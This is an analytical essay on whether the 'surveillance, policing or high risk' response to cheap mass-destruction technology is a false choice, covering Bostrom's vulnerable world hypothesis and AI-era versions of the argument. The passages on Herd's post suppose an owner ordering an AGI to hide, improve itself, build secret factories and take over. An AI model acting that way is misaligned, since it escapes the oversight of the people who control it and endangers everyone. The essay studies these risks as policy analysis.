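# Is the choice between surveillance, policing and high risk a false one? Objections to an argument from offense-dominance

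## The argument that leaves only surveillance, policing or high risk

Some writers on catastrophic risk believe that a society in which many people can cheaply cause mass destruction has only three options. The first is surveillance, which means watching the whole population closely enough to notice an attack in preparation. The second is policing, which means using force to stop people, firms and states from acquiring or using the dangerous capability. The third is to do neither and live with a high risk of catastrophe. We call this claim the trilemma. Critics think it presents a false choice. They say that destructive power comes in degrees, that societies adapt to new dangers, and that talk of a forced choice gives authoritarian governments an excuse.

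The closest published source for this argument is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which takes its main examples from nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Later writers applied similar reasoning to AI.

### Offense-dominance and the vulnerable world

A technology is offense-dominant if causing harm with it takes far fewer resources than preventing or absorbing that harm. For example, a brick costs almost nothing, but shutters for a whole high street cost a lot, and a vandal needs only one unshuttered window. otto.barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, call this the "many-to-one" problem, in which defenders must secure many weak points and an attacker needs one success. According to *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024), autonomous cyberattacks and disinformation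 campaigns also often take fewer resources than an effective defence against them.

Still, towns tolerate the risk of thrown bricks. The ratio of costs heavily favors the attacker, but the sums are small and a broken window can be replaced the next day. So offense-dominance produces the trilemma only if the harm is also too large to recover from.

Bostrom's paper is about harm of that size. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of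 at least 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now. Bostrom gives it three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disfavours.
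- **Limited global governance.** States have no reliable way to solve coordination problems among themselves when vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** There are a great many actors, both individuals and states, with the usual human spread of motives. Many of them pursue money, power or comfort, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls these last few the apocalyptic residual. They are important to the argument because threats of punishment don't deter them. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. The motives he lists for mass destruction include ideological hatred, revenge, delusion and curiosity about what would happen.

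His central example is a counterfactual he calls "easy nukes", in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He labels this a Type-1 vulnerability, meaning a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, with the world as it is, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The trilemma is about this type. His other types involve powerful actors with incentives to use destructive force, many people each doing a little damage (as with greenhouse gas emissions), and accidents nobody foresaw.

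### The argument step by step

Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the trilemma runs like this:

1. Some technology makes mass destruction cheap.
2. The technology spreads until many actors can use it.
3. At least a few of those actors are willing to use it, and no threat of punishment will deter them.
4. No defence can prevent or absorb the damage at a bearable cost.
5. Therefore a society must detect attackers before they act (surveillance), forcibly keep the means out of their hands (policing), or accept a high risk of catastrophe.

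An example with invented numbers shows how premises 2 and 3 work together. Suppose each capable person has a one-in-a-million chance per year of carrying out an attack, independently of everyone else. If *N* people are capable, the chance of at least one attack in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^*N*. With 10,000 capable people that is about 1 per cent. With a million it is 63 per cent, and with ten million an attack is almost certain. The chance rises because the technology has reached more people, even though nobody has become more malicious.

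The number of attacks needed to cause devastation depends on whether each attack does limited damage, like a bomb that destroys one city, or can spread by itself, like an engineered disease.

The argument depends most on premise 4. Without it, the other premises describe a nasty, expensive problem of a kind people already know how to live with. The conclusion follows fairly naturally once premise 4 is accepted, because if you can't deter the attacker and can't limit the damage, you have to stop the attack before it happens, by finding the person or removing the means.

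Surveillance and policing are hard to separate in practice. Detecting a plot is useless unless somebody intervenes, and a ban is hard to enforce if nobody checks for violations. Bostrom combines them in the term "preventive policing," which means surveillance and interception reliable enough to stop almost any individual or small group.

The trilemma condenses several texts into three options, which is one reason not to credit it to Bostrom. He lists four possible ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing the distribution of people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He sees limited promise in the first two, and concludes that a *general* ability to stabilize such a world would require far more policing and governance than exists today. He allows that targeted measures could give partial protection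 against some black balls, and he does not judge whether ubiquitous surveillance would be worth having overall.

A similar argument, with two options instead of three, has reached a larger audience. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Suleyman and Bhaskar describe a "dilemma" in which both new technologies and their absence might lead to catastrophic or dystopian outcomes. Penguin, the publisher, summarizes the two sides on its *Michael Bhaskar* page as the harms of unchecked openness and "overbearing surveillance". But Suleyman and Bhaskar mean their dilemma as a warning, and they define a "narrow path", a balance between openness and closure that would avoid both outcomes, whereas the trilemma includes no way to avoid all three of its options.

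### The version for AI

Seth Herd's post on the forum LessWrong, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), comes closest to presenting all three options in one text. Herd assumes that developers have learned to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work) that reliably follows its owners' orders, and he asks what the owners will do with it.

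If one developer were far ahead of everyone else, it could use its system to stop anyone else from building one. AI safety writers call this a pivotal act. Herd expects slower progress, so the leading system would have to use more conventional methods, such as hacking rival projects to sabotage them, then monitoring the world for new ones. The attempt might fail or escalate to nuclear war. If nobody tries, AGI spreads, and sooner or later some owner orders a system to hide, improve itself and take over. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played once, with a growing number of players, in which whoever attacks first probably wins.

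A forcible pivotal act corresponds to policing, and the spread of AGI until disaster corresponds to high risk. Herd also suggests that a coalition of loosely cooperating AGIs and their directors could prevent further spread through surveillance of everyone, though he adds that this would not be a nice outcome if it meant the end of privacy. He doesn't claim that these are the only options. He hopes the first people to control AGI will declare a global moratorium and share the benefits widely, and he thinks humanity could survive a handful of government-controlled systems for a while, as it has survived nine nuclear powers.

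One reader objected that if the first attacker wins, then a first strike is itself a successful pivotal act, so pivotal acts can't be all that hard. Herd conceded that the same capabilities serve both purposes. He worried instead that such acts are likely to be bloody, that decent people will put them off, and that the worst actor may go first. I think this preserves the danger but gives up the original reason for it, since the argument now depends on decent people's restraint rather than on technical difficulty.

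Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, reach a similar pattern by another route. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that favours an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI. They sketch four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and rate the dangers of each:

| Scenario | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
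| Off Switch and Halt: states build the means to stop AI development, and eventually use them | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project: the US government races for unilateral control | Low | High | High |
| Threat of Sabotage: states deter one another's AI projects | Low | High | Mid |
| Light-Touch: companies carry on much as now | High | Mid | Mid |

"Lock-in" means getting stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse as low wherever somebody restricts who can build the most capable systems, and high only where nobody does. These ratings are very close to the trilemma, though they are judgements rather than measurements. Barnett and Scher doubt that investment in defensive technology would make the Light-Touch world safe, because some weapons, especially biological ones, seem much easier to build than to defend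 against.

However, their preferred scenario fits the three options badly. An off switch would involve monitoring specialized chips and the projects that use them, and enforcing limits on those projects, which is much narrower than watching a whole population.

### How the choice could be false

A forced choice can fail because it leaves out an option. The missing option here might be Herd's moratorium, if states agreed to it and kept to it without much force. It might also be narrow controls on a few critical materials or machines, or adaptation, which means accepting that a capability will spread and reducing the damage it does.

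The argument can also fail because the options come in degrees and can be combined. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) propose to keep dangerous AI from rogue actors through export controls, information security and safeguards on AI systems. They say these measures are not a permanent solution, but would give society time to strengthen critical infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. A society that followed their advice would do some policing, run some risk, and use the time to reduce that risk.

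Whether partial measures help depends on how many people are capable of an attack to begin with. In the invented example above, halving that number from 10,000 to 5,000 halves the yearly risk, but halving it from ten million to five million leaves the chance of an attack above 99 per cent. People who find the trilemma convincing tend to have the second situation in mind, while their critics tend to be thinking of the first.

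Or a premise may be false. Premise 2 holds only if capability spreads widely, and premise 4 holds only if defence remains hopeless once it has. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, held that nobody can control a technology that becomes over a hundred times cheaper in half a decade. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) calls this too deterministic, arguing that risky capabilities would diffuse gradually from the major laboratories through many individual decisions, which people could make differently. On defence, even otto.barten and Martin, who see a basic asymmetry in the attacker's favour, conclude that the balance for advanced AI is uncertain.

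A different sort of objection is that the trilemma does political harm. A ruler might cite it to justify cameras in every home. That would be a reason to take care over how and where people make the argument, but it would not make any premise false, just as a true report that a bank is short of cash is still true if it starts a run on the bank. The trilemma could also be a bad argument even if no government ever abused it. Bostrom accepts that stronger means of social control could help despotic regimes protect themselves from rebellion, which is consistent with his hypothesis.

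### What "high risk" means

If "high risk" just means whatever risk remains when a society refuses both surveillance and policing, the choice can't be false, because every society either does at least one of the two or does neither. But under that definition, "high risk" could mean any level of danger. A world with excellent vaccines, hardened infrastructure and a tiny chance of disaster would count as "high risk", and so would a world close to disaster.

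On this reading, a critic who offers adaptation as a fourth option is describing a version of the third and claiming that it is fairly safe. However we classify adaptation, the critic has to show that the remaining risk is low, and the defender has to show that it is high even after a society has done everything else it reasonably can.

"High" risk also needs to be defined by a probability and a period of time. A 0.01 per cent chance of devastation each year adds up to about 1 per cent over a century, a 0.1 per cent chance to nearly 10 per cent, and a 1 per cent chance to 63 per cent. Someone might accept a good deal of surveillance to avoid a 63 per cent risk but very little to avoid a 1 per cent risk. Bostrom himself says that the strength of the reason his hypothesis gives for surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

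## The strongest case that there is no other option

People who defend the trilemma mostly argue by elimination. They consider the other ways a society could respond to a cheap weapon of mass destruction and give a reason why each would fail. Bostrom does this most carefully, beginning with an alternative history.

### Easy nukes

On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Lord Rutherford, a founder of nuclear physics, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the physics had turned out differently and anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by running a current through a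 piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

Szilard first tries to keep the discovery secret, so he has to persuade other physicists not to publish anything that leads towards it. Few will listen unless he tells them why, but telling them spreads the secret. Meanwhile, ordinary progress in physics makes the idea easier to find, until any inventive science student could work it out.

In this scenario, Szilard goes to Einstein, and together they convince President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded government facilities. The government can't explain the ban in public, which makes it hard to defend in politics or in court. Universities close their physics departments, and many of the physicists who lose their jobs wonder what the secret is. Some of them guess it, and some of those boast about it to a colleague or publish it because they oppose the ban. Spies carry it abroad,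 where scientists would have discovered it anyway.

Bostrom points out in a note that when many people can each act alone, the chance that at least one of them will act tends towards certainty. If, hypothetically, 500 people know a secret and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing it, the chance that it stays secret is below 1 per cent. In a similar real case, the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. The article's writer thought secrecy protected the nuclear establishment from scrutiny.

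The remaining option is to control the materials, but no modern society can do without metal. A government could ban glassmaking and confiscate windowpanes, but bits of glass would lie around for a long time, and people would hide batteries. The political will for this would probably appear only after bombs had destroyed a few cities. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, attackers go on to destroy many more cities, people abandon the rest, and society gives up glass and electricity. The authorities enforce the rules with paid informers, police raids on private homes and continuous digital monitoring, and they may execute people on the spot for possessing forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb. The survivors still remember the method, so the danger returns as soon as somebody relearns how to make sheet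 glass and a generator.

The surveillance in this story comes too late to save many of the cities, so the story is poor evidence that surveillance works. But it does describe an imaginable technology that secrecy, bans and confiscation would all fail to stop. They fail because Bostrom stipulates that the ingredients are in every home, the trick is simple to pass on, and the explosion may be impossible to defend against. Real nuclear weapons don't have the first two properties, and he partly credits treaties and anti-proliferation efforts for the fact that only nine states have them.

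### The remedies Bostrom rejects

Bostrom also considers remedies in general terms, for whatever dangerous technology might turn up. Six of them stop short of watching everyone.

The most drastic option is to give up technology. A complete stop would end nearly all invention everywhere. He thinks this is unrealistic and would do so much harm that it would be an existential catastrophe in its own right. But he supports holding back particular technologies. He would discourage laser isotope separation, which could make uranium easier to enrich, and he wants to slow dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, so that the defence comes first or soon after. Even a month's delay could matter if a technology creates a risk every month until its defences are ready. However, he thinks some weapons might stay ahead of any defence even when both technologies are mature, so selective restraint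 may not be enough.

A society could also try to change people's motives. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from easy-to-use weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. The estimate is this low because so little is known about the next weapon. Suppose the residual is 8,000 people, and devastating civilization with the weapon takes somewhere between 1 and 8,000 attackers, with every order of magnitude in that range equally likely. Cutting the residual to 4,000 then prevents the devastation only if the weapon takes between 4,000 and 8,000 attackers, which is about 8 per cent of the range on a logarithmic scale.

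The estimate depends heavily on spreading the probability that way. Someone with reason to believe the next weapon would take thousands of separate attackers should expect much more from the same change in motives. Bostrom also thinks screening staff could help for the first few years after a discovery, when perhaps only specialists in certain laboratories can use it. The remedy is nearly useless against a weapon with which one person can end civilization, and only partly effective against the others.

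Bostrom calls censorship a stopgap at best, because even a perfectly kept secret doesn't stop someone else from making the same discovery. His historical examples mostly support this. Szilard had partial success in persuading colleagues to hold back work on fission. US agencies tried and failed to block strong encryption in the 1970s and 1980s. When scientists argued over whether to publish certain research on bird flu, the argument may have drawn more attention to it. But Bostrom adds that a truly successful suppression might leave no public record, so his list would miss the cases that count against him. The examples show that secrecy often fails, but a stopgap is still valuable if a defence is on the way.

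He considers restricting materials and equipment a great way to deal with some threats, so it may be enough for some technologies. But it fails when the economy needs the ingredients in too many places, or when they are already everywhere by the time somebody notices the dangerous use.

Bostrom argues that punishment isn't enough to deter people from using a sufficiently destructive technology, even if every culprit is certain to get caught, because the apocalyptic residual would attack anyway. That seems right about the residual, but the people who blow up cities in his thought experiment also include extortionists. They presumably want to survive and keep the money, so a good chance of prison might put them off. Deterrence would reduce the number of attacks, but not to zero.

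More caution and more risk assessment are the weakest alternatives, and on their own they are close to useless against cheap weapons that many people have. One laboratory's caution does nothing to stop people who want to cause a massacre. Risk assessment helps only if it leads to some other measure, and it can do harm by drawing attention to a dangerous idea.

### What "not general solutions" means

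Bostrom concludes that the last four of these remedies "are not general solutions", meaning that no single one would work against every possible invention. The trilemma needs the stronger claim that for some real invention nothing else will work. The first claim doesn't imply the second, just as the fact that every antibiotic fails against some bacterium doesn't mean that some bacterium resists them all. Easy nukes is an imaginary invention against which nothing else works. Ruling out general solutions doesn't establish whether any real technology resembles it.

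The remedies may also work better together. Screening might limit a weapon to specialists for several years, which could be long enough to build a defence. Bostrom mentions this possibility but warns that the protection from partial measures might not last.

Popular versions of the argument often omit these qualifications. In Nautilus' *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn’t Ready* (2019), Phil Torres, a scholar of global catastrophic risks, attributes to Bostrom the view that universal, invasive surveillance is the only defence against a global catastrophe. Torres's own concern is the third option in the trilemma, living with the risk. The political scientist Daniel Deudney uses the word "omniviolence" for a world in which a few people can kill a great many, which Torres illustrates with a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Three people program ten million tiny explosive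 drones and send them to New York in three trucks. If a tenth of the drones find a target, they kill a million people. A state that can't protect its citizens from this loses much of its reason to exist, so Torres thinks surveillance might be better than repeated catastrophes. Torres admits that defensive technology might turn out to be ahead of offensive technology, in which case the scenario fails.

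### Why not wait for a real black ball?

A sceptic could accept the argument so far and still want to see an actual black ball before building anything intrusive. Bostrom replies that there may not be time. Building a system reliable enough to stop almost every plotter would take many years, and winning political support for it would also take time. There might be only days or hours of warning, for example if a blogger explains how anyone could misuse a newly published laboratory result. International agreements are also slow. The superpowers achieved only limited disarmament despite decades of fear of nuclear war, although governments did deal successfully with damage to the ozone layer. So he suggests that states could build the capacity for intensive surveillance in advance and leave it mostly unused, though he admits that this may make oppression more likely.

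The point about timing makes the trilemma far more demanding. A society can no longer keep its privacy until it has evidence of a particular danger, and people have to give up some safety from their own governments because of a weapon nobody can yet describe. But if warnings are likely to be short, there is also reason to prepare defences early. Some defences don't require anyone to know the exact threat, including the better air filters and outbreak monitoring that Bostrom himself recommends.

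### AI and the supply of cheap weapons

Felix Choussat, who writes on LessWrong about the spread of AI, goes further than Bostrom and thinks the vulnerable world hypothesis is likely correct. He expects that once AI systems do enormous amounts of intellectual labour in basic science, many ways to make cheap and extremely destructive weapons will become apparent.

Choussat's article *AI and Cheap Weapons* begins with weapons that already exist. He argues that expertise is often the scarce ingredient in biological and chemical weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had plenty of money, but the anthrax it grew was a harmless vaccine strain and its sarin was too impure to kill on a massive scale. Choussat thinks technical help would have made the cult's weapons many orders of magnitude deadlier, and that a sufficiently capable AI system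 could provide such help. He makes an exception for nuclear weapons, because advice doesn't remove the cost of enriching uranium.

One cult's blunders are weak evidence for "many orders of magnitude", since a group that gets better advice can still fail at something else. Choussat's point about chemical weapons seems more important for the trilemma. Governments enforce the ban on these weapons largely by controlling precursor chemicals, and he worries that AI could find ways to make the same weapons, or new ones, from uncontrolled chemicals. If so, restricting materials would become less effective in a case where it now does a lot of good. He is less certain about cyberattacks. He doesn't know whether attack or defence will win when both sides have advanced AI, but he expects attackers to do well against old, badly maintained systems that society depends on.

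AI systems also get cheaper to train. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and in 2021 it cost $5. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* distinguishes two effects of this trend: more developers can reach any given level of performance, and each developer can reach a higher level than before. Because of the second effect, the biggest spenders may stay ahead even as older capabilities spread.

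The first effect supports the trilemma, since many people may later have a capability that only a few companies have today. The second effect suggests that those companies will usually encounter a new danger before others do. Some critics want to use this interval, called the adaptation buffer, to prepare defences.

### The case for a monopoly

Some people conclude that one central authority must control the most capable AI. They argue that if a society gives everyone powerful AI and relies on better defences, it must defend against every weapon an attacker might use, including those nobody has thought of. Even if its defences against pandemics worked, an attacker could turn to swarms of tiny drones, or to mirror bacteria, which would be made of mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognize. If a single cheap weapon has no affordable defence, the plan fails. Mutual deterrence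 doesn't help much, because it becomes less reliable as more actors acquire the weapon.

On this view, the United States and China should get the most powerful AI first and use their lead to keep such weapons from everyone else, much as Washington and Moscow once cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons. Other people could still use AI, for example in medicine, but only after the authorities had removed or restricted its dangerous abilities.

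The obvious worry is what two governments would do with so much power. Supporters of the monopoly answer that advanced AI would create enormous wealth, so a few mildly generous rulers could give everybody a very good life at little cost to themselves. That might reassure someone who cares only about living standards, but it offers nothing to people who want a say in how they are governed.

The single-weapon argument has force even if each possible superweapon probably has an affordable defence. Suppose there are ten such weapons, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of having one. The chance that all ten do is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. With twenty weapons it is 12 per cent. But the same arithmetic counts against a monopoly, which has to stop every attempt to build a forbidden system, year after year, and fails if it misses one.

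Advocates of monopoly sometimes add that the cost of defence grows exponentially with the number of threats and attackers, while the cost of attack grows only linearly, because attackers can put all their effort into the weakest point. They argue, for example, that releasing two diseases at once is much cheaper than preparing for several pandemics, and that an attacker can beat missile defences with faster missiles, more missiles, or a bomb hidden in a shipping container.

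These examples make it plausible that defence costs more than attack, but they don't show that the cost of defence grows exponentially with the number of threats. If every threat needs its own defence, ten threats cost roughly ten times as much as one, which is linear growth. If one defence works against several threats, as clean indoor air does against many airborne germs, the cost grows more slowly. The defender is worse off against an attacker who can send *k* missiles at any one of *m* cities, because every city then needs enough interceptors for *k* missiles. That cost is proportional to *m* × *k*, which still isn't exponential. The cost would grow exponentially if every combination of threats needed a separate defence, since ten threats form 1,023 combinations, but a vaccine, for example, usually still works when a second disease is spreading.

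So the exponential claim is an assertion, but its supporters don't need it. If stopping each dollar's worth of attack costs a thousand dollars, the defender will go broke under linear growth too.

### A growing number of owners

Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* also ends in central control, but doesn't assume that anyone wants to destroy the world. The owners of advanced AI might attack because they want power, or because they expect someone else to attack if they don't. Their dilemma is played only once, so they can't be encouraged to cooperate by the threat of punishment in a later round. Each new owner also makes a bargain harder to keep.

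Herd argues that even if AI also improves defence, particularly the security of computer networks, an attacker can bypass those networks. The attacker could order its AI system to hide, build self-replicating factories, underground or far from Earth if necessary, and keep developing weapons until one works. This assumes that a secret industry can grow very large before anyone notices, even though the other owners also have powerful AI systems and strong reasons to look for it.

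In a footnote, Herd quotes Eli Tyre, who has reached a similar conclusion. Tyre thinks the need for a pre-emptive pivotal act depends on whether somebody can cheaply or quietly develop and use a way of fighting that favours the attacker or the more intelligent side. He thinks such a method is likely to exist because of adverse selection, which presumably means that attackers will look for whatever method has these features. This is a better argument than the one about exponential costs because it explains how society could still be in trouble even if defence were ahead in most areas.

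Herd's scenario resembles a vulnerability Bostrom calls "safe first strike", in which powerful actors gain by attacking first. Bostrom thinks this vulnerability calls for effective global governance, and finds it unclear how a state's surveillance of its own citizens would help. As long as only a few actors own advanced AI, inspecting them would be enough, so Herd's argument is a reason to watch everyone only if almost anyone can own it.

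### Attackers' advantages without a monopoly

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, gives more concrete reasons for thinking that AI often favours attack. A defence against an engineered disease takes longer to develop than the disease takes to spread, and many viruses still have no cure. Operators of power grids and water systems leave software flaws unrepaired for years or even decades, a problem known as "patch lag", because the equipment can't stop running, the software's maker has gone out of business, or other parts work only with the old version. The Chrome browser, which gets frequent updates, resists attack better. The paper also cites the Strategic Defense Initiative, a Cold War programme to intercept nuclear missiles, which cost a great deal and never produced an impermeable shield.

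Biology supports the trilemma best of these, because spending money can't make a virus multiply more slowly. Delays in patching software are partly due to lack of money and neglect, so a government could shorten some of them, for example by paying to replace the software at a waterworks.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that attackers have these advantages but reject a monopoly. A state seeking one would need a huge facility that is easy to see by satellite, and they expect its rivals to attack or sabotage the project before it could dominate them. They also dismiss a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and nobody could verify compliance. They prefer a standoff in which major states deter one another, combined with a joint effort to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small rogue states.

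For that effort they want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, tracking where they are and preventing smuggling. In the thought experiment's terms, they are betting that AI depends on something more like plutonium than glass. The bet looks reasonable as long as dangerous systems need large numbers of specialized chips. But physics fixes roughly how much fissile material a bomb needs, whereas the computing power needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Controls on chips would therefore work best at first and weaken over time.

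### The premises that carry the case

The case still depends most on the premise that some real technology will have no affordable defence. Bostrom assumes such a technology in his thought experiment. Hendrycks and colleagues infer from biology and infrastructure that attackers have an advantage, and advocates of monopoly expect that at least one of many possible weapons will have no affordable defence.

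The case also depends on the technology spreading too widely for controls on a few materials or sites to work. Policing several hundred laboratories or data centres is very different from policing eight billion people. The technology must also spread quickly. If it took ten years, screening, secrecy and delay might hold the danger back long enough for someone to develop a defence, but they could do little if it spread in a weekend.

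Finally, defenders of the argument must show that surveillance and policing pass the test that the other remedies failed. Bostrom claims only that existing technology, used to the fullest, could plausibly stabilize "a considerable chunk" of the cases in which many people can cause mass destruction. How much it could achieve depends on how long an attack takes to prepare and how visible the preparations are. If surveillance is also only a partial remedy, it should be compared with all the other partial remedies combined.

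## The objection that destructive power comes in degrees

People usually state the trilemma as if many people either can or can't cause mass destruction, and a defence either works or doesn't. Critics object that all real capabilities come in degrees. From one year to the next, a weapon might become slightly cheaper, more reliable, deadlier or more widely available. They argue that if danger rises by degrees, society can also reduce it by degrees, perhaps by half or nine tenths, without watching everyone.

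Whether this objection holds depends mostly on how much harm one successful attack does. Preventing half the attacks prevents half the deaths if each attack kills a limited number of people, but it may hardly help if a single attack can ruin civilization.

### Four quantities

The word "capability" covers at least four things that can change separately:

- *N*, the number of people able to attempt an attack
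- *p*, the fraction of them who are willing, and try, in a given year
- *s*, the share of attempts that succeed
- *D*, the damage done by each success, counted here in deaths

When people say that a technology is spreading, they mean that *N* is rising. Deterrence lowers *p*. Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of motive and money but a poor success rate, so Choussat's worry about AI giving such groups technical advice is largely about *s*. The expected number of deaths per year is *N* × *p* × *s* × *D*, so halving any one of the four halves the expected deaths.

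*p* and *D* also affect one another. Bostrom points out that malicious hackers already act from many of the motives he fears, including extortion, ideology and curiosity, but that far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear weapon than to hack a city's computers. So *p* probably falls as *D* rises. But *p* could also jump once somebody had destroyed a city this way, because everyone would know it could be done.

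### Bounded and unbounded harm

Harm is bounded if each attack can do only limited damage. A bomb destroys only what is within range, so the total damage grows with the number of bombs. Harm is unbounded if it spreads or sustains itself, so that one successful attack can devastate civilization. A contagious disease is the usual example, and mirror bacteria may be another. "Unbounded" here means that a small attack can cause a disaster of any size, up to killing everyone.

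Expected damage, *NpsD*, is the relevant measure when harm is bounded. If harm is unbounded, even one success is intolerable, so the relevant measure is the probability that anyone succeeds. That probability is about 1 − e^(−*Nps*) if attempts succeed or fail independently, where *Nps* is the expected number of successes.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten million people are capable of an attack, one in a million of them tries each year, and 30 per cent of attempts succeed. That makes ten attempts and three successes in an average year. The table compares a weapon that kills 10,000 people per success with one that needs to succeed only once.

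| Expected successes per year | Expected deaths, at 10,000 per success | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30,000 | 95% |
| 1.5 (halved) | 15,000 | 78% |
| 0.3 (cut tenfold) | 3,000 | 26% |
| 0.03 (cut a hundredfold) | 300 | 3% |

Partial prevention does a lot of good against the bounded weapon: halving the number of successful attacks saves 15,000 lives a year, and halving it again saves another 7,500. With the unbounded weapon, the same effort still leaves a 78 per cent chance of catastrophe within the year.

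The lower rows are more encouraging for the critics. A hundredfold cut might not take a police state, because the effects of separate measures multiply. Seven measures that each halve the expected number of successes, and don't overlap, cut it 128-fold and bring the yearly chance down to about 2 per cent. None of the seven would look worthwhile if tested alone against the 95 per cent. The cut also has to last, since a hundredfold cut kept up for ten years carries the same total risk, 26 per cent, as a tenfold cut kept up for one.

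The 95 per cent figure also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they may not be. Suppose all ten attackers follow the same recipe from the internet, and there is a 30 per cent chance that it works for everyone and a 70 per cent chance that it works for no one. The expected number of successes is still three, but the chance of at least one falls to about 30 per cent. Catching half the attackers would do almost nothing to reduce that chance, whereas halving the chance that the recipe works would halve it. If attackers share their methods, there are fewer independent attempts than attackers, though defenders of the trilemma tend to imagine thousands of independent attempts.

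Sotos's *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) presents a formal model of unbounded harm. Sotos models how long civilizations last, on Earth or elsewhere, once biotechnology gives thousands or millions of individuals the power to end them. If *E* people have this power and each has a probability *P* per year of using it successfully, the chance that civilization survives for *y* years is (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*), which is close to e^(−*EPy*). The model assumes that the first success ends civilization and that attempts that fall short have no effect on its survival.

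In this model the average survival time is about 1/(*EP*) years. If *P* is one in a million, a civilization with a thousand capable people lasts a thousand years on average, and one with a million lasts a year. So even here the number of capable people comes in degrees and greatly affects survival time, and only the damage is all or nothing. Sotos also summarizes a 2013 model by Cooper in which mortality comes in degrees too. A critic who objects that the trilemma treats capability as all or nothing should therefore say which of the four quantities they mean, since an argument can reasonably treat *D* that way if the weapon is contagious and lethal enough.

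### Bostrom's graded definition

Bostrom himself answers much of this objection. He says that the more destructive a single incident would be, the harder it can be to cause while the world still counts as vulnerable, and he illustrates this by comparing several imaginary weapons.

In "very easy nukes", anyone, however unskilled, can make a portable thermonuclear bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, which is definitely a vulnerability. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Bostrom thinks this might not qualify, because most cities would probably escape, although well-funded terrorist groups would become more dangerous. In "moderately easy bio-doom", five such people also need a year, but they make a biological agent that can kill billions if released at a single place. Bostrom counts this as a vulnerability because he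 expects that somebody would probably destroy civilization within a few years.

The two moderately easy weapons take the same effort, so they differ almost entirely in *D*. If each small bomb killed 50,000 people (an illustrative figure), attackers would need 24,000 bombs to kill 1.2 billion people, but only one release of the biological agent.

His original easy nukes scenario lies in between. One person can destroy a city but probably not civilization, because it would be very hard to carry hundreds of bombs to hundreds of cities without getting caught. The scenario still counts because he finds it plausible that hundreds of people would each destroy a city. They wouldn't need to coordinate or even know of one another. In the terms used above, this is bounded harm with a very large *Nps*.

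Bostrom also sets the bar for devastation very high. A death toll of 15 per cent of the population is more than double the combined share killed by the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War. His economic alternative, a halving of world GDP, is larger than any fall on record. Estimates put the loss in the Great Depression at no more than 15 per cent, and the world economy had made up most of it a few years later. He chose this bar rather than extinction because he wanted a level of harm bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic changes in how states govern. He presumes that even people who deeply distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it if that were truly necessary to prevent occasional region-wide destruction.

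The bounded weapon in the table falls far short of this standard. At 10,000 deaths per success, attackers would need to succeed 120,000 times to kill 1.2 billion people, and they succeed only three times a year. Bostrom's definition therefore doesn't support using that weapon to argue for watching everybody.

So the charge doesn't refute Bostrom's paper, but it does apply to shorter versions of the argument. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, describes the hypothesis as the view that at some level of technology civilization almost certainly perishes unless it takes extraordinary preventive measures. A reader who knows only this sentence can't distinguish moderately easy nukes from moderately easy bio-doom. Bostrom himself introduces the hypothesis informally in nearly the same words before giving the precise version. His urn metaphor also encourages people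 to think of a technology as simply black or not, though he includes shades of grey.

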